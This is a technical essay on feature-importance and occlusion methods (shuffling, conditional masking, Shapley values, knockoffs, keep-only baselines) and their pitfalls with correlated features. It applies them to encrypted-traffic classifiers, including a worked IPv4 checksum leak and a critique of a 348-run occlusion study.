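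The inflation can be very large on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted house values in the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 entries and 13 features, using a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, a zoning variable, gave it an importance score of about 220. The variance of the house values is about 84, so the model with ZN shuffled did far worse than predicting the average value for every house. When they replaced ZN with values that fitted the other features, the score fell to 0.72 with one method and 54 with another. The product terms are probably the cause, because multiplying an implausible pair of values can give an extreme result. The random forest was much less affected on this dataset, but the type of model doesn't reliably indicate how large the problem will be.

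Checking the correlations beforehand isn't enough either. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, trained random forests on data that included the sine and cosine of the same random angle as two features. These have a correlation of zero, but each nearly determines the other. Shuffling gave both features much higher scores than conditional masking did.

Another of their datasets had two groups of three features, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and two independent features. Shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional masking ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc consider the conditional ranking correct, though that is open to the same dispute as before. But shuffling would produce a tie for a linear model with equal weights on equally variable features, so ranking the independent features last looks wrong by either standard. The inflation of the correlated features'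 scores was minor in a group with a correlation of 0.25.

They propose a way to detect the problem in random forests. They shuffle a feature and measure how far each input then lies from the training examples in the same leaf, the final group into which a tree sorts it. They compare this distance with the distance after shuffling an added feature of random numbers. If the first distance is clearly larger, the forest is extrapolating and the importance score is suspect. The check lost its power as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, so it would probably work poorly on a classifier that takes hundreds of raw bytes.

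Whether a large drop on unfamiliar inputs is a false alarm depends on where the classifier will be used. Molnar and colleagues object to shuffling partly because such inputs will probably never occur in use. This is a good objection for combinations such as pregnant men, but it is weaker for shortcuts, because their links to other features may break outside the collected data, along with their link to the label. If an app moves to another app's old server and keeps its name, the mismatched address and SNI will occur in real traffic, and the model's errors on that combination matter.

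### A checksum that gives away hidden addresses

Protocol rules make some features depend on each other. IPv4, a widely used version of the Internet Protocol, puts a checksum in each packet's header. The checksum is computed partly from the packet's addresses, so it still contains information about them after a tester overwrites them.

Here is a 20-byte IPv4 header, written as ten two-byte words in hexadecimal, before and after a tester zeroes the addresses:

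```
before: 4500 0073 0000 4000 4011 b861 c0a8 0001 c0a8 00c7
after:  4500 0073 0000 4000 4011 b861 0000 0000 0000 0000
```

The last four words are the addresses 192.168.0.1 and 192.168.0.199, and b861 is the checksum. To compute it, the sender adds the other nine words in one's-complement arithmetic, where any carry beyond the four hexadecimal digits is added back in at the right-hand end. The sender then flips every bit of the result, so all ten words of an undamaged header add up to ffff.

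The zeroed header still contains enough to work out the sum of the hidden words:

1. The visible words other than the checksum add up to 4500 + 0073 + 0000 + 4000 + 4011 = c584.
2. Adding the checksum gives c584 + b861 = 17de5. Moving the carry to the right-hand end gives 7de5 + 1 = 7de6.
3. The hidden words must make up the difference, which is ffff − 7de6 = 8219.

The original addresses confirm this: c0a8 + 0001 + c0a8 + 00c7 = 18218, and 8218 + 1 = 8219.

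A classifier only has to tell these two addresses apart from the others in the dataset, so it can use this sum even though the sum isn't enough to reconstruct them. If the server were 192.168.0.200 instead, the sum would be 821a. Among 100 pairs of machines with random addresses, the chance that at least two pairs have the same sum is about 7%. The sum also stays the same when the sender and receiver swap, so it identifies the two machines in both directions of a flow.

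A classifier may be able to use the checksum without learning the arithmetic. Packets sent between the same two machines have the same checksum if their other header fields are identical, so a model can learn to associate b861 directly with an app. If the length or identification number changes from packet to packet, the checksum changes too, and the model would have to learn the addition, which is difficult for a decision tree. The calculation shows what information is available, but not whether any particular classifier uses it.

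The leak matters most in a retrained test. If the new model learns to recognise servers by their checksums, accuracy barely drops, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model can classify the traffic without address information. In a fixed-model test, the leak affects the result only if the original model had already learned to use the checksum. Conditional masking has a different problem, because it must choose addresses that agree with the checksum. In a small dataset, the only pair that fits may be the true one, which leaves the addresses unchanged.

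The tester can prevent the leak by recomputing the checksum after changing the addresses. With the addresses set to zero, the correct checksum is ffff − c584 = 3a7b, which contains no information about the original addresses. Hiding the checksum along with the addresses also works. The TCP and UDP checksums need the same treatment because they cover the addresses too. They also cover the payload, which makes the addresses harder to isolate, but the packet that opens a TCP connection usually has no payload.

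Wickramasinghe and colleagues list the IP addresses and the checksum as separate fields in their occlusion experiments. Because the checksum is computed partly from the addresses, it still carries information about them when the tester hides only the addresses and doesn't recompute it. Wang and colleagues treat checksums as task-agnostic, but when the addresses predict the label, the checksum can too, so a test that hides identifiers should also hide the checksum.

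### Which way the drop moves

The table shows how each kind of dependence tends to change the drop, compared with hiding an independent feature that the model uses just as much.

| Dependence | Zeros or random values, fixed model | Conditional masking, fixed model | Retrained test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model combines several copies | Down | Down | Down |
| Copies exist, but the model ignores them | No change | Down | Down |
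| Hiding the feature creates unfamiliar combinations | Usually up | Little change | Little change |
| A visible checksum depends on the hidden field | Down if the model uses the checksum | Down | Down if the new model learns to use it |

More than one row can apply to the same field. If a tester randomises the server address but leaves the SNI and the checksum alone, the unfamiliar combinations may increase the drop while the remaining copies reduce it. A 5-point drop could then be the net result of two much larger errors in opposite directions.

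## Can joint, conditional or keep-only tests repair this?

Researchers have proposed dealing with correlated features by hiding related features together, replacing a feature with values that fit the rest of the input, or training a model on the suspect feature alone.

### Hiding related features together

In joint occlusion, the tester hides a group of features at once and measures the resulting drop in accuracy. This exposes the model that took a majority vote of the server address, port and SNI, because hiding all three lowers its accuracy by 50 points. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know for importance hidden by correlation is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then retrain the model. They also point out that you can't calculate the joint result from the single-feature scores.

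If the tester shuffles, all the values in the group should come from the same flow, so that the new address, port and SNI belong to one real server. Shuffling each field separately would create servers that don't exist.

The tester also has to decide which features belong together. Some share an origin, such as the address, port and SNI, which all identify the server. Others are linked by an exact rule, such as a checksum and the fields it covers. The tester can find both kinds from protocol documents alone.

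When there is no such document, the tester can cluster features by how strongly they are associated. Foote and Krizanc did this with sparse principal component analysis, which builds a few weighted sums of features and pushes most of the weights to zero. On artificial data with 150 features in six correlated blocks, they replaced the features with six sums and shuffled the sums. Shuffling and conditional masking then gave very similar scores. On data from prostate cancer patients, they reduced 630 genes to seven sums, but some sums were still correlated, and the two methods still scored those sums differently.

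Clustering can group shortcuts with legitimate features, because any two features that predict the same label are associated with each other. For example, a server address may end up in a group with the packet sizes that a traffic classifier is supposed to use. A large drop for that group would not show whether the classifier relies on the address. Measuring the association separately within each class helps, because the label is constant there and can't cause it.

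A tester who doesn't know the groups in advance has many combinations to test. Twelve header fields form 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,096 subsets in all, and 20 fields form more than a million subsets.

### Dividing the drop between features

A group's drop doesn't show how much each member contributed. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a popular way to divide it. The tester starts with every field hidden and restores them one at a time, recording how much accuracy rises when field i comes back. The Shapley value of field i is its average gain over all possible orders:

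φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of fields, v(S) is the accuracy when only the fields in S are intact, and the sum runs over every set S that excludes field i. The fraction is the share of all possible restoration orders in which exactly the fields in S are restored before field i.

In the majority-vote model, the first field restored raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, the second raises it to 100%, and the third adds nothing. Each field is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets an average credit of (25 + 25 + 0) / 3, or 16.7 percentage points. This is a clear improvement on hiding one field at a time, which showed no drop in accuracy for any of the three.

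Sharing credit among fields can also hide the one that the model relies on. Suppose ten fields are copies of one another, the original model reads only one of them, and the tester retrains a model for every subset. A retrained model needs only one copy, so the first copy restored always adds 50 points and the others add nothing. Each field gets 5 points on average, including the one that the original model reads. A tester who investigates only fields above 10 points would dismiss all ten.

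The exact calculation needs every subset of features, so Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained 1,024 random forests for a dataset with ten yes-or-no features. Testers usually keep one fixed model and sample only some of the orders.

With a fixed model, averaging over subsets doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated Shapley values for their linear regression with product terms on the Boston Housing data. The model predicted 6.0 for one house, but the Shapley value for the property tax feature alone was 448. The calculation had averaged in predictions for implausible combinations of features, including a prediction of about −1,000.

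### Drawing plausible replacements

Conditional masking addresses those implausible combinations. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, motivate it with a medical example. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill. Ordinary shuffling breaks the links from complications to both severity and death, so a drop in accuracy could come from breaking either one. Shuffling complications only among equally ill patients preserves the link to severity.

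Severity of illness is one variable, whereas most datasets have many, often with continuous values. Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own trees to form the groups. For each tree, they:

1. measure its accuracy on the examples that it didn't train on
2. take the values at which the tree splits the related features, and use them to divide the examples into cells
3. shuffle the tested feature within each cell and measure accuracy again
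4. subtract the second accuracy from the first.

They then average over all the trees. For example, if a tree splits the time to live at 64 and the packet length at 500 bytes, there are four cells. Each flow gets a window size from another flow in its cell, so a window typical of one operating system rarely ends up with another system's time to live.

They tested this on artificial data with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the rest had no effect. Over 500 repetitions, ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. Shuffling within cells scored the two correlated features with a weight of 5 nearly the same as their independent counterparts, but still somewhat overrated the correlated features with weights of 2 and 0.

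The near tie, which Strobl and colleagues count as a success because it matches the weights, suggests that the cells are coarse and the method conditions only loosely. For a model that had learned the linear rule perfectly, exact conditional draws would give each correlated feature only about 13% of its counterpart's score, because the other three mostly determine its value.

The effect on real data was modest. In a forest that used 104 chemical properties to predict whether 310 short protein fragments would bind, one property rose from 11th to 7th place and another fell from 8th to 9th, but the correct ranking is unknown.

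Foote and Krizanc say the procedure also becomes very slow on large datasets, and they propose their leaf-distance check, TRIP, to find out whether the procedure is needed. To test whether a feature's distance differs from that of the random numbers by more than chance, they randomly swap the two distances for each input, recompute the average difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a more extreme difference than the real one.

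On data with two features correlated at 0.75 and six independent ones, TRIP's p-values for the correlated pair were between about 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. In the group with a correlation of 0.25, where the inflation was minor, most p-values were above 0.3. TRIP is useful as a warning, but it doesn't correct the score, and it works only for tree-based models.

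### Gaussian transformations and knockoffs

Borgonovo and colleagues' methods work with any type of model. The first builds on a simpler idea from Fisher and colleagues, which predicts the feature from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors between examples, and adds them to the predictions. The new values stay near plausible ones but can still be impossible. If the predicted packet size is 1,400 bytes and the shuffled error is 200, the new size is 1,600 bytes, which may be more than the network allows.

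To prevent this, they convert each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to positions on a normal distribution. They predict, shuffle and add back on that scale, then convert the result to the original scale. Any result beyond the range of the original data becomes the largest or smallest value in it. They prove that the new data follow the same distribution as the original if the converted features are jointly normal, an assumption known as a Gaussian copula.

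Their second method replaces the shuffled errors with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the label, that has the same relationship to the other features as the original. Swapping the original and its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features. A feature that predicts no better than its knockoff probably adds no information beyond the other features. Knockoffs can also test several features together. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes one such test, by Watson and Wright, which measures what one set of features contributes beyond another.

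In the ten-feature experiment with a correlation of 0.9, both of Borgonovo and colleagues' methods came close to the correct conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network. The results for the random forest varied more. They also trained a neural network on the Boston Housing data, where the highway access feature's score was about 300% higher with shuffling than with the first method and about 200% higher than with knockoffs.

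The two methods should give the same answer when the Gaussian assumption holds, but here they differ by about a third. They differed far more on the zoning variable in the linear regression. So at least one of them is substantially wrong on real data, and a tester who used only one wouldn't notice the error.

Header fields are harder to handle because some have no meaningful order. Window sizes can be ranked, but the numerical order of ports (443 before 8080, for example) or addresses doesn't matter for classification. A tester could draw ports and addresses from real flows whose other fields have similar values, but would then have to choose again which fields to match.

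### Should the replacement depend on the other features?

Conditional masking can miss a shortcut even when it samples from the exact conditional distribution. Suppose two apps differ in their packet sizes, which are legitimate evidence, and each has its own server address in the recording. The model uses only the address. Conditional masking replaces each address with one that occurs with the same packet sizes, but only the original address does, so the input doesn't change and accuracy stays at 100%. If the apps later move to new servers, the model will fail. The better a shortcut and a legitimate feature each predict the label, the more closely they predict each other, so conditional masking is least able to detect the shortcuts that predict the label best.

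Whether a method hides one feature or averages over subsets also matters. In this example, the tests give:

| Test | Points for the address | Points for the packet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling one feature | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional masking of one feature | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values with shuffling | 50 | 0 |
| Shapley values with conditional masking | 25 | 25 |

The last row splits the credit because whichever feature is restored first can stand in for the other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an equivalent example to argue against conditioning. The function in that example returns its first input and ignores the second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, so conditional Shapley values give the ignored input half the credit.

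Their argument rests on a distinction between features in the world and the inputs a program receives. An app's server may well determine both its address and its packet sizes, but inside the program these inputs are separate causes of the output, and a tester can set one without changing the others. To find out what an input does, the tester should therefore intervene on it without preserving its usual relationship with the others. Janzing and colleagues conclude that replacement values should be drawn unconditionally, and that values for several hidden inputs should be drawn jointly so that they still fit one another.

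Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the disease rather than one model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

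They tried both cases. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the unconditional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model that ranking starts with the features that change the prediction most when set to the average.

The second case is better evidence because it used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the drug response from 40 of them, so the correct genes were known. With a Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. However, an unconditional ranking worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation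 took six hours.

Chen and colleagues also explain why crediting unused features can be useful. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned body mass index some credit, because the model used waist circumference and other correlated features. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. A traffic researcher could use it to look for indirect dependence on removed addresses.

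Frye and colleagues defend conditioning more strongly. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of real people, yet its score for sex was zero with unconditional replacement. Conditional scores were similar for both models.

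This is a strong objection if the aim is to detect unfair treatment, because other features can reveal a person's sex. It is weaker if the aim is to detect shortcuts, because the two networks behave alike only while the usual relationships between features hold, and a shortcut test is meant to show what happens when they don't. If the sex field alone changed, only the old network's predictions could change. The unconditional scores reflect this difference.

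A second objection, which applies whatever the purpose of the test, is that models can behave erratically on unrealistic inputs. In one experiment, Frye and colleagues made outliers by changing 5 of 20 related features and trained a detector that found every outlier. Unconditional Shapley values failed to rank the five changed features highest for between a quarter and two-thirds of the outliers, depending on the noise, while conditional values made far fewer mistakes. A developer could also exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so unconditional scores assign that feature no importance.

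*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses known causal relationships between features to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. That would suit packet headers better than most data, because protocol documents describe the dependencies between many fields.

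For a shortcut test, unconditional replacement, such as shuffling, is the better starting point because it can detect reliance on a field that other features duplicate. Conditional masking is a useful comparison. If shuffling causes a large drop in performance and conditional masking causes none, either the model relies on information that the other features duplicate, or it makes errors on the unfamiliar inputs that shuffling creates. A small drop under conditional masking doesn't rule out reliance on the field.

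### Keeping only the suspect feature

In a keep-only test, the tester hides everything except the suspect feature and trains a new model on what remains. The tester then compares the model's accuracy with that of guessing.

The best-known examples come from natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence, called the hypothesis, shouldn't reveal the answer on its own. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for about 67% of the large dataset SNLI and 53% of another, MultiNLI, where guessing would get about a third. People paid to write contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "never". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural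 Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also beat guessing on several other datasets.

These results show that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. If an address and an SNI each determine the label, a model trained on the address alone will be 100% accurate whether the deployed classifier uses the address, the SNI or neither. Like other tests that retrain a model, this one never runs the deployed classifier.

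A classifier can also rely much more on one available shortcut than on another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on photographs with backgrounds or watermarks that correlated with the class. When they randomised these cues in the test images, the classifiers trained with backgrounds did worst, those trained with watermarks did fairly well, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut may make a model rely more on a stronger one.

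High accuracy on part of an input may not come from a shortcut. In *Artifacts or Abduction?*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Some of this may come from careless test design, but a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options, which takes real knowledge.

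Low accuracy in a keep-only test also proves little. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with simple patterns that a model can find only by reading both sentences. They then looked for such patterns in the SNLI examples that researchers had considered hard because hypothesis-only models got them wrong. Adding simple patterns from the first sentence to a hypothesis-only model solved 15% of these examples.

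The same can happen in network traffic. Suppose researchers record two apps with two phones and two servers, and each combination of phone and server appears equally often:

| Phone's address | Server's address | App |
|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | Server 1 | Chat |
| Phone 1 | Server 2 | Video |
| Phone 2 | Server 1 | Video |
| Phone 2 | Server 2 | Chat |

A model given only the phone's address or only the server's gets 50%, while a model given both gets 100%. A tester who suspects addresses in general will probably keep both and find the shortcut, but one who tests each field separately will miss it. To rule out other shortcuts like it, the second tester would have to train a model on each of the 66 pairs of 12 header fields.

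## What did 348 occlusion runs on traffic classifiers find?

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used several of these methods in a study presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They hid groups of header fields separately and together, and ran keep-only tests on headers and on encrypted payloads. They trained a new model for every occlusion, so the drops in performance don't directly measure any one model's reliance on the hidden features.

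*ET-BERT* (2022) introduced one of the study's two pretrained classifiers and tested it on tasks ranging from malware detection to recognising TLS 1.3 traffic. This classifier processes bytes as one long sequence, much as a language model processes text. The other, YaTC, was published a year later and arranges the bytes in a grid that keeps the packets separate.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used two datasets and picked ten classes at random from each, so guessing would score about 0.10. They recorded one of the datasets, *CipherSpectrum*, themselves by sending automated browsers to popular websites. Its download page at the University of New South Wales lists 120,000 connections to 40 domains, recorded between January and March 2024. The other dataset is CSTNET-TLS1.3. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as traffic captured on the backbone of a Chinese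 research network in 2021.

They also varied which part of the traffic the model receives, using twelve input designs. One design is a single packet, and another is a burst, a group of packets sent close together. The other ten take bytes from one-way or two-way flows, with five designs for each:

- the first bytes of the flow
- the first bytes of its first few packets, taken together
- the first bytes of any few consecutive packets, taken together
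- the first bytes of each of its first few packets
- the first bytes of each of any few consecutive packets.

Not every occlusion makes sense for every design. For example, the SNI appears only near the start of a connection, so the researchers occluded it only in the six designs that begin there.

| What they hid | Replacement | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 |
| Addresses and ports | Random bytes | 12 |
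| Addresses, ports and SNI | Random bytes | 6, CipherSpectrum only |
| Addresses, ports and session fields | Random bytes | 6 |
| Addresses, ports and time fields | Random bytes | 6 |
| All of the fields above | Random bytes | 6 |
| Addresses, ports, SNI and payload | Random bytes, with zeros for the payload | 12 |
| Everything except the encrypted payload | Zeros | 6 |

The addresses include MAC addresses, which identify devices on a local network. The session fields are the sequence and acknowledgment numbers, the IP checksum, and the IP identification number, which counts packets from a pseudo-random starting value. The time fields are the window size and the TCP options, which include the timestamps.

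### Addresses and ports

With every field visible, ET-BERT's accuracy averaged 0.96 and YaTC's 0.90. With random addresses and ports, the averages were 0.51 and 0.62. Averaging the study's individual results for each dataset separately gives very different drops:

| Dataset | Classifier | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherSpectrum | ET-BERT | 0.96 | 0.33 | 63 points |
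| CipherSpectrum | YaTC | 0.87 | 0.44 | 43 points |
| CSTNET | ET-BERT | 0.96 | 0.70 | 26 points |
| CSTNET | YaTC | 0.93 | 0.81 | 12 points |

The input design matters even more. ET-BERT's accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 on single CSTNET packets, but from 0.96 to 0.10 on the first bytes of one-way CipherSpectrum flows. An accuracy of 0.10 is no better than guessing, but it doesn't mean the rest of the flow is useless. YaTC scored 0.51 on the same design, although its input was 1,600 bytes and ET-BERT's was 640.

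The SNI results are harder to believe. The researchers labelled CipherSpectrum by SNI, so a model that could read the name should score almost perfectly, and its score should drop sharply when the name is randomised. Instead, ET-BERT's average fell from 0.17 to 0.16 and YaTC's from 0.44 to 0.38. The researchers suggest that ET-BERT's inputs were too short to contain the name, and that the name's position varies between browsers.

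ET-BERT's score also had little room to fall, since it was already near 0.10 on five of the six designs. YaTC did have the name in its input in at least some designs. The researchers estimate that an input of more than 700 bytes from the start of a connection generally includes the SNI, and YaTC received the first 1,600 bytes of each two-way flow. With random addresses and ports it scored 0.36 on this design, and randomising the SNI as well only lowered that to 0.34. So YaTC probably had the source of the label in its input but didn't learn to use it. A small drop after retraining can therefore mean that the model didn't learn to use a feature, even when that feature determines the label.

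### Why the later runs start without addresses

The researchers used the runs with random addresses and ports as the baseline for the other header occlusions, because addresses and ports can hide the effect of occluding other features. If a model gets 96% of flows right from addresses alone, randomising the sequence numbers will hardly change its accuracy, even if a model without addresses would rely heavily on those numbers.

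On the six designs where they tested session and time fields, this baseline was 0.63 for ET-BERT and 0.60 for YaTC. They report these averages:

| Additional fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Session fields | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Time fields | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The reported drops are therefore 6 and 5 points for session fields, and 6 and 4 points for time fields. The individual results give drops of 5.5 and 4.2 points for session fields, and 6.2 and 3.3 points for time fields. Three of the four reported drops are thus slightly too large, apparently because the study rounds some averages down.

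The session-field result has a more serious problem. The baseline keeps the original IP checksum, which is computed partly from the addresses, so a model may still get some information about them. The session-field runs also randomise the checksum, so part of the drop could come from losing this leftover address information rather than the sequence numbers. The leftover information may also make the drop for addresses and ports too small.

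The time-field runs avoid this problem because the checksum is intact before and after occlusion. A baseline with a random checksum would have avoided it in the session-field comparison too.

### Hiding both groups at once

The single-packet runs on CSTNET are the study's clearest example of redundancy. All of these models had random addresses and ports:

| Additional fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
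|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Session fields | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Time fields | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Session fields, time fields and SNI | 0.83 | 0.69 |

For ET-BERT, the separate drops are 1 and 3 points, but the joint drop is 14. For YaTC, the separate drops are 4 points each and the joint drop is 21. ET-BERT would seem not to rely on either group if only the separate drops were measured.

This is probably because the leading digits of both sequence numbers and timestamps identify a connection, which helps a model when packets from that connection are in both the training and test sets. A new model trained without usable sequence numbers can recognise connections by their timestamps, and vice versa.

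The last row also randomises the SNI, so it tests more than the two groups. This is unlikely to explain ET-BERT's drop, because ET-BERT sees only the first 128 bytes of a single packet, and in a typical opening message the headers and the fields before the SNI take up more than that. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) also states that CSTNET leaves out the client's opening message, which would mean there was no SNI to randomise, though Guan and colleagues describe discarding that message themselves. Even if the message was present, it would make up only a small share of the packets.

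The redundancy doesn't appear everywhere. Here are the drops averaged over the six designs, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Classifier | Session fields | Time fields | Sum of the two | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET | ET-BERT | 3.7 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| CSTNET | YaTC | 4.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| CipherSpectrum | ET-BERT | 7.3 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| CipherSpectrum | YaTC | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

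On CipherSpectrum, the joint drop is about equal to the sum of the separate drops, even though the joint runs also randomised the SNI. So two groups of fields that substitute for each other in one dataset may not do so in another.

In a separate comparison, the researchers prepared the inputs as each classifier's developers had proposed. When they hid all the suspect fields, average accuracy over the two datasets fell from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC. These drops include the effect of addresses and ports.

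The study calls accuracy after this full occlusion "absolute performance", which seems too strong. The fields it lists as randomised don't include the time to live, for example. *Less is More* (2025) proposes a traffic classifier built from a few header fields and packet timings, and it includes the time to live because that field can give information about the network path. So ET-BERT's remaining 0.83 on single CSTNET packets may depend partly on how many routers lie between the recording point and each server.

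Guan and colleagues later ran a fixed-model test on the same two datasets, with their own classifier, FLARE. FLARE never receives addresses, ports or the SNI. After training, they masked one field at a time:

| Masked field | Change on CipherSpectrum | Change on CSTNET |
|---|---|---|
| IP identification number | −1.36 points | −1.19 points |
| Checksum | −0.97 | +1.33 |
| Acknowledgment number | −0.73 | −0.87 |
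| Sequence number | −0.83 | −1.58 |
| Window size | −1.02 | −1.51 |

They conclude that FLARE doesn't rely heavily on any of these fields. That is plausible, partly because they kept all packets from one flow on the same side of the split, so recognising a connection wouldn't help on the test set. But they masked only one field at a time. FLARE needs a joint test as well, because ET-BERT lost only 1 and 3 points on CSTNET packets when each of the two groups was removed alone, but the drop was large when both were removed together.

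### Constant and random payloads

Some researchers have argued that encryption leaves faint patterns in the payload that a neural network can learn. To test this, Wickramasinghe and colleagues added a third condition, random bytes, to their payload-only comparison of the original encrypted bytes with the constant FF.

| Encrypted payload | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Original bytes | 0.12 | 0.30 |
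| Constant bytes | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Random bytes | 0.12 | 0.30 |

YaTC scored the same on average with the original encrypted bytes as with random ones, and the two scores differed by at most 2 points in each of the 12 pairs of runs. If YaTC had been learning patterns in the encryption, the random bytes should have lowered its accuracy.

All three versions keep the payload's length, which is probably how YaTC did better than guessing. Constant bytes scored 6 to 13 points higher than the original bytes in all 12 pairs. This is the study's most convincing result, although the pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same recordings.

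YaTC scored 9 points lower with the random version than with the constant one, although both contain the same information about the label. The difference must therefore come from how easily the model learns. The header tests also used random bytes to hide the fields, and their drops of about 3 to 6 points are smaller than the drop that noise caused here. Noise probably lowered scores much less in the header tests, because a payload can fill hundreds of bytes and a sequence number only four. But the researchers didn't repeat those tests with constant bytes, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

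ET-BERT stayed at 0.12 throughout. The researchers think it can't use payload length because it reads traffic without explicit packet boundaries. Another possible reason is that it received only 128 bytes of a single packet, so payloads of 300 and 1,300 bytes would both fill the input and look equally long.

YaTC lost accuracy when the researchers truncated the constant payloads, which also fits the length explanation, but the losses were uneven. Cutting a quarter of the input lowered its average accuracy by about 4 points, and two-fifths of that drop came from one design, single CSTNET packets, where accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.24. This may be because many CSTNET packets are nearly full-sized, so a shorter input makes them indistinguishable.

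These results apply only to the encrypted bytes in a payload. The opening packets of a TLS connection contain some readable text, so the researchers excluded designs that start with those packets from this test. They also defined an occlusion that keeps the whole payload, including the readable part, but give no results for it.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* shows that the readable part of a payload can be very useful to a classifier even though the encrypted part isn't. In its CSTNET experiments, a model reached 63% accuracy when the researchers shuffled the bytes of all the payloads, and 61% when they shuffled only the first packet's payload. When they shuffled every payload except the first, it reached 89%. The first packet can contain readable parts of the server's reply, while the later ones are mostly encrypted.

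### Accuracy can rise when more is hidden

The headers-only test replaces the payload with zeros of a uniform length. ET-BERT averaged 0.63 in this test, the same as its baseline with the payload present, while YaTC fell from 0.60 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that ET-BERT relies entirely on headers for classification and that YaTC relies mainly on them.

A model can still read the payload's original length from the "headers" after the payload is replaced with zeros. *Less is More* points out that the total-length field in the IP header counts the header and payload together.

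The averages also cover only the six designs that don't start at the beginning of a connection. On the other six, which include the readable opening messages, hiding the payload lowered YaTC's average from 0.66 to 0.52. That is a drop of 14 points instead of 3, though some of it may come from losing the SNI on CipherSpectrum.

ET-BERT's results on those six designs are stranger. These are its accuracies on four of them, all from CSTNET, next to YaTC's:

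| Input | ET-BERT with payload | ET-BERT without | YaTC with payload | YaTC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bytes of a one-way flow | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| First packets of a one-way flow, together | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| First bytes of a two-way flow | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| First packets of a two-way flow, together | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Hiding the payload raised ET-BERT's accuracy by 10 to 18 points and lowered YaTC's by 11 to 13. More information can't explain ET-BERT's gain, because the best possible classifier could always ignore the payload and so would gain nothing from having it hidden.

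ET-BERT evidently wasn't the best possible classifier. The payload may have lowered its accuracy, as the encrypted bytes seem to have lowered YaTC's. Making the payloads equally long may also have put the later headers in predictable positions, which would help a model that reads all the bytes as one sequence. ET-BERT's retrained accuracy changed by up to 18 points in the opposite direction from the amount of information in its input, so a 5-point drop after hiding a header field could also be partly due to a change in how well the model trains.

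### How precise are the results?

The study reports 180 accuracies for CipherSpectrum and 168 for CSTNET. The total of 348 matches the number of experiments, so each accuracy appears to come from one run. The researchers report no repeat runs or uncertainty intervals. By comparison, Yu and colleagues used three or five random seeds per experiment, and Guan and colleagues averaged five runs.

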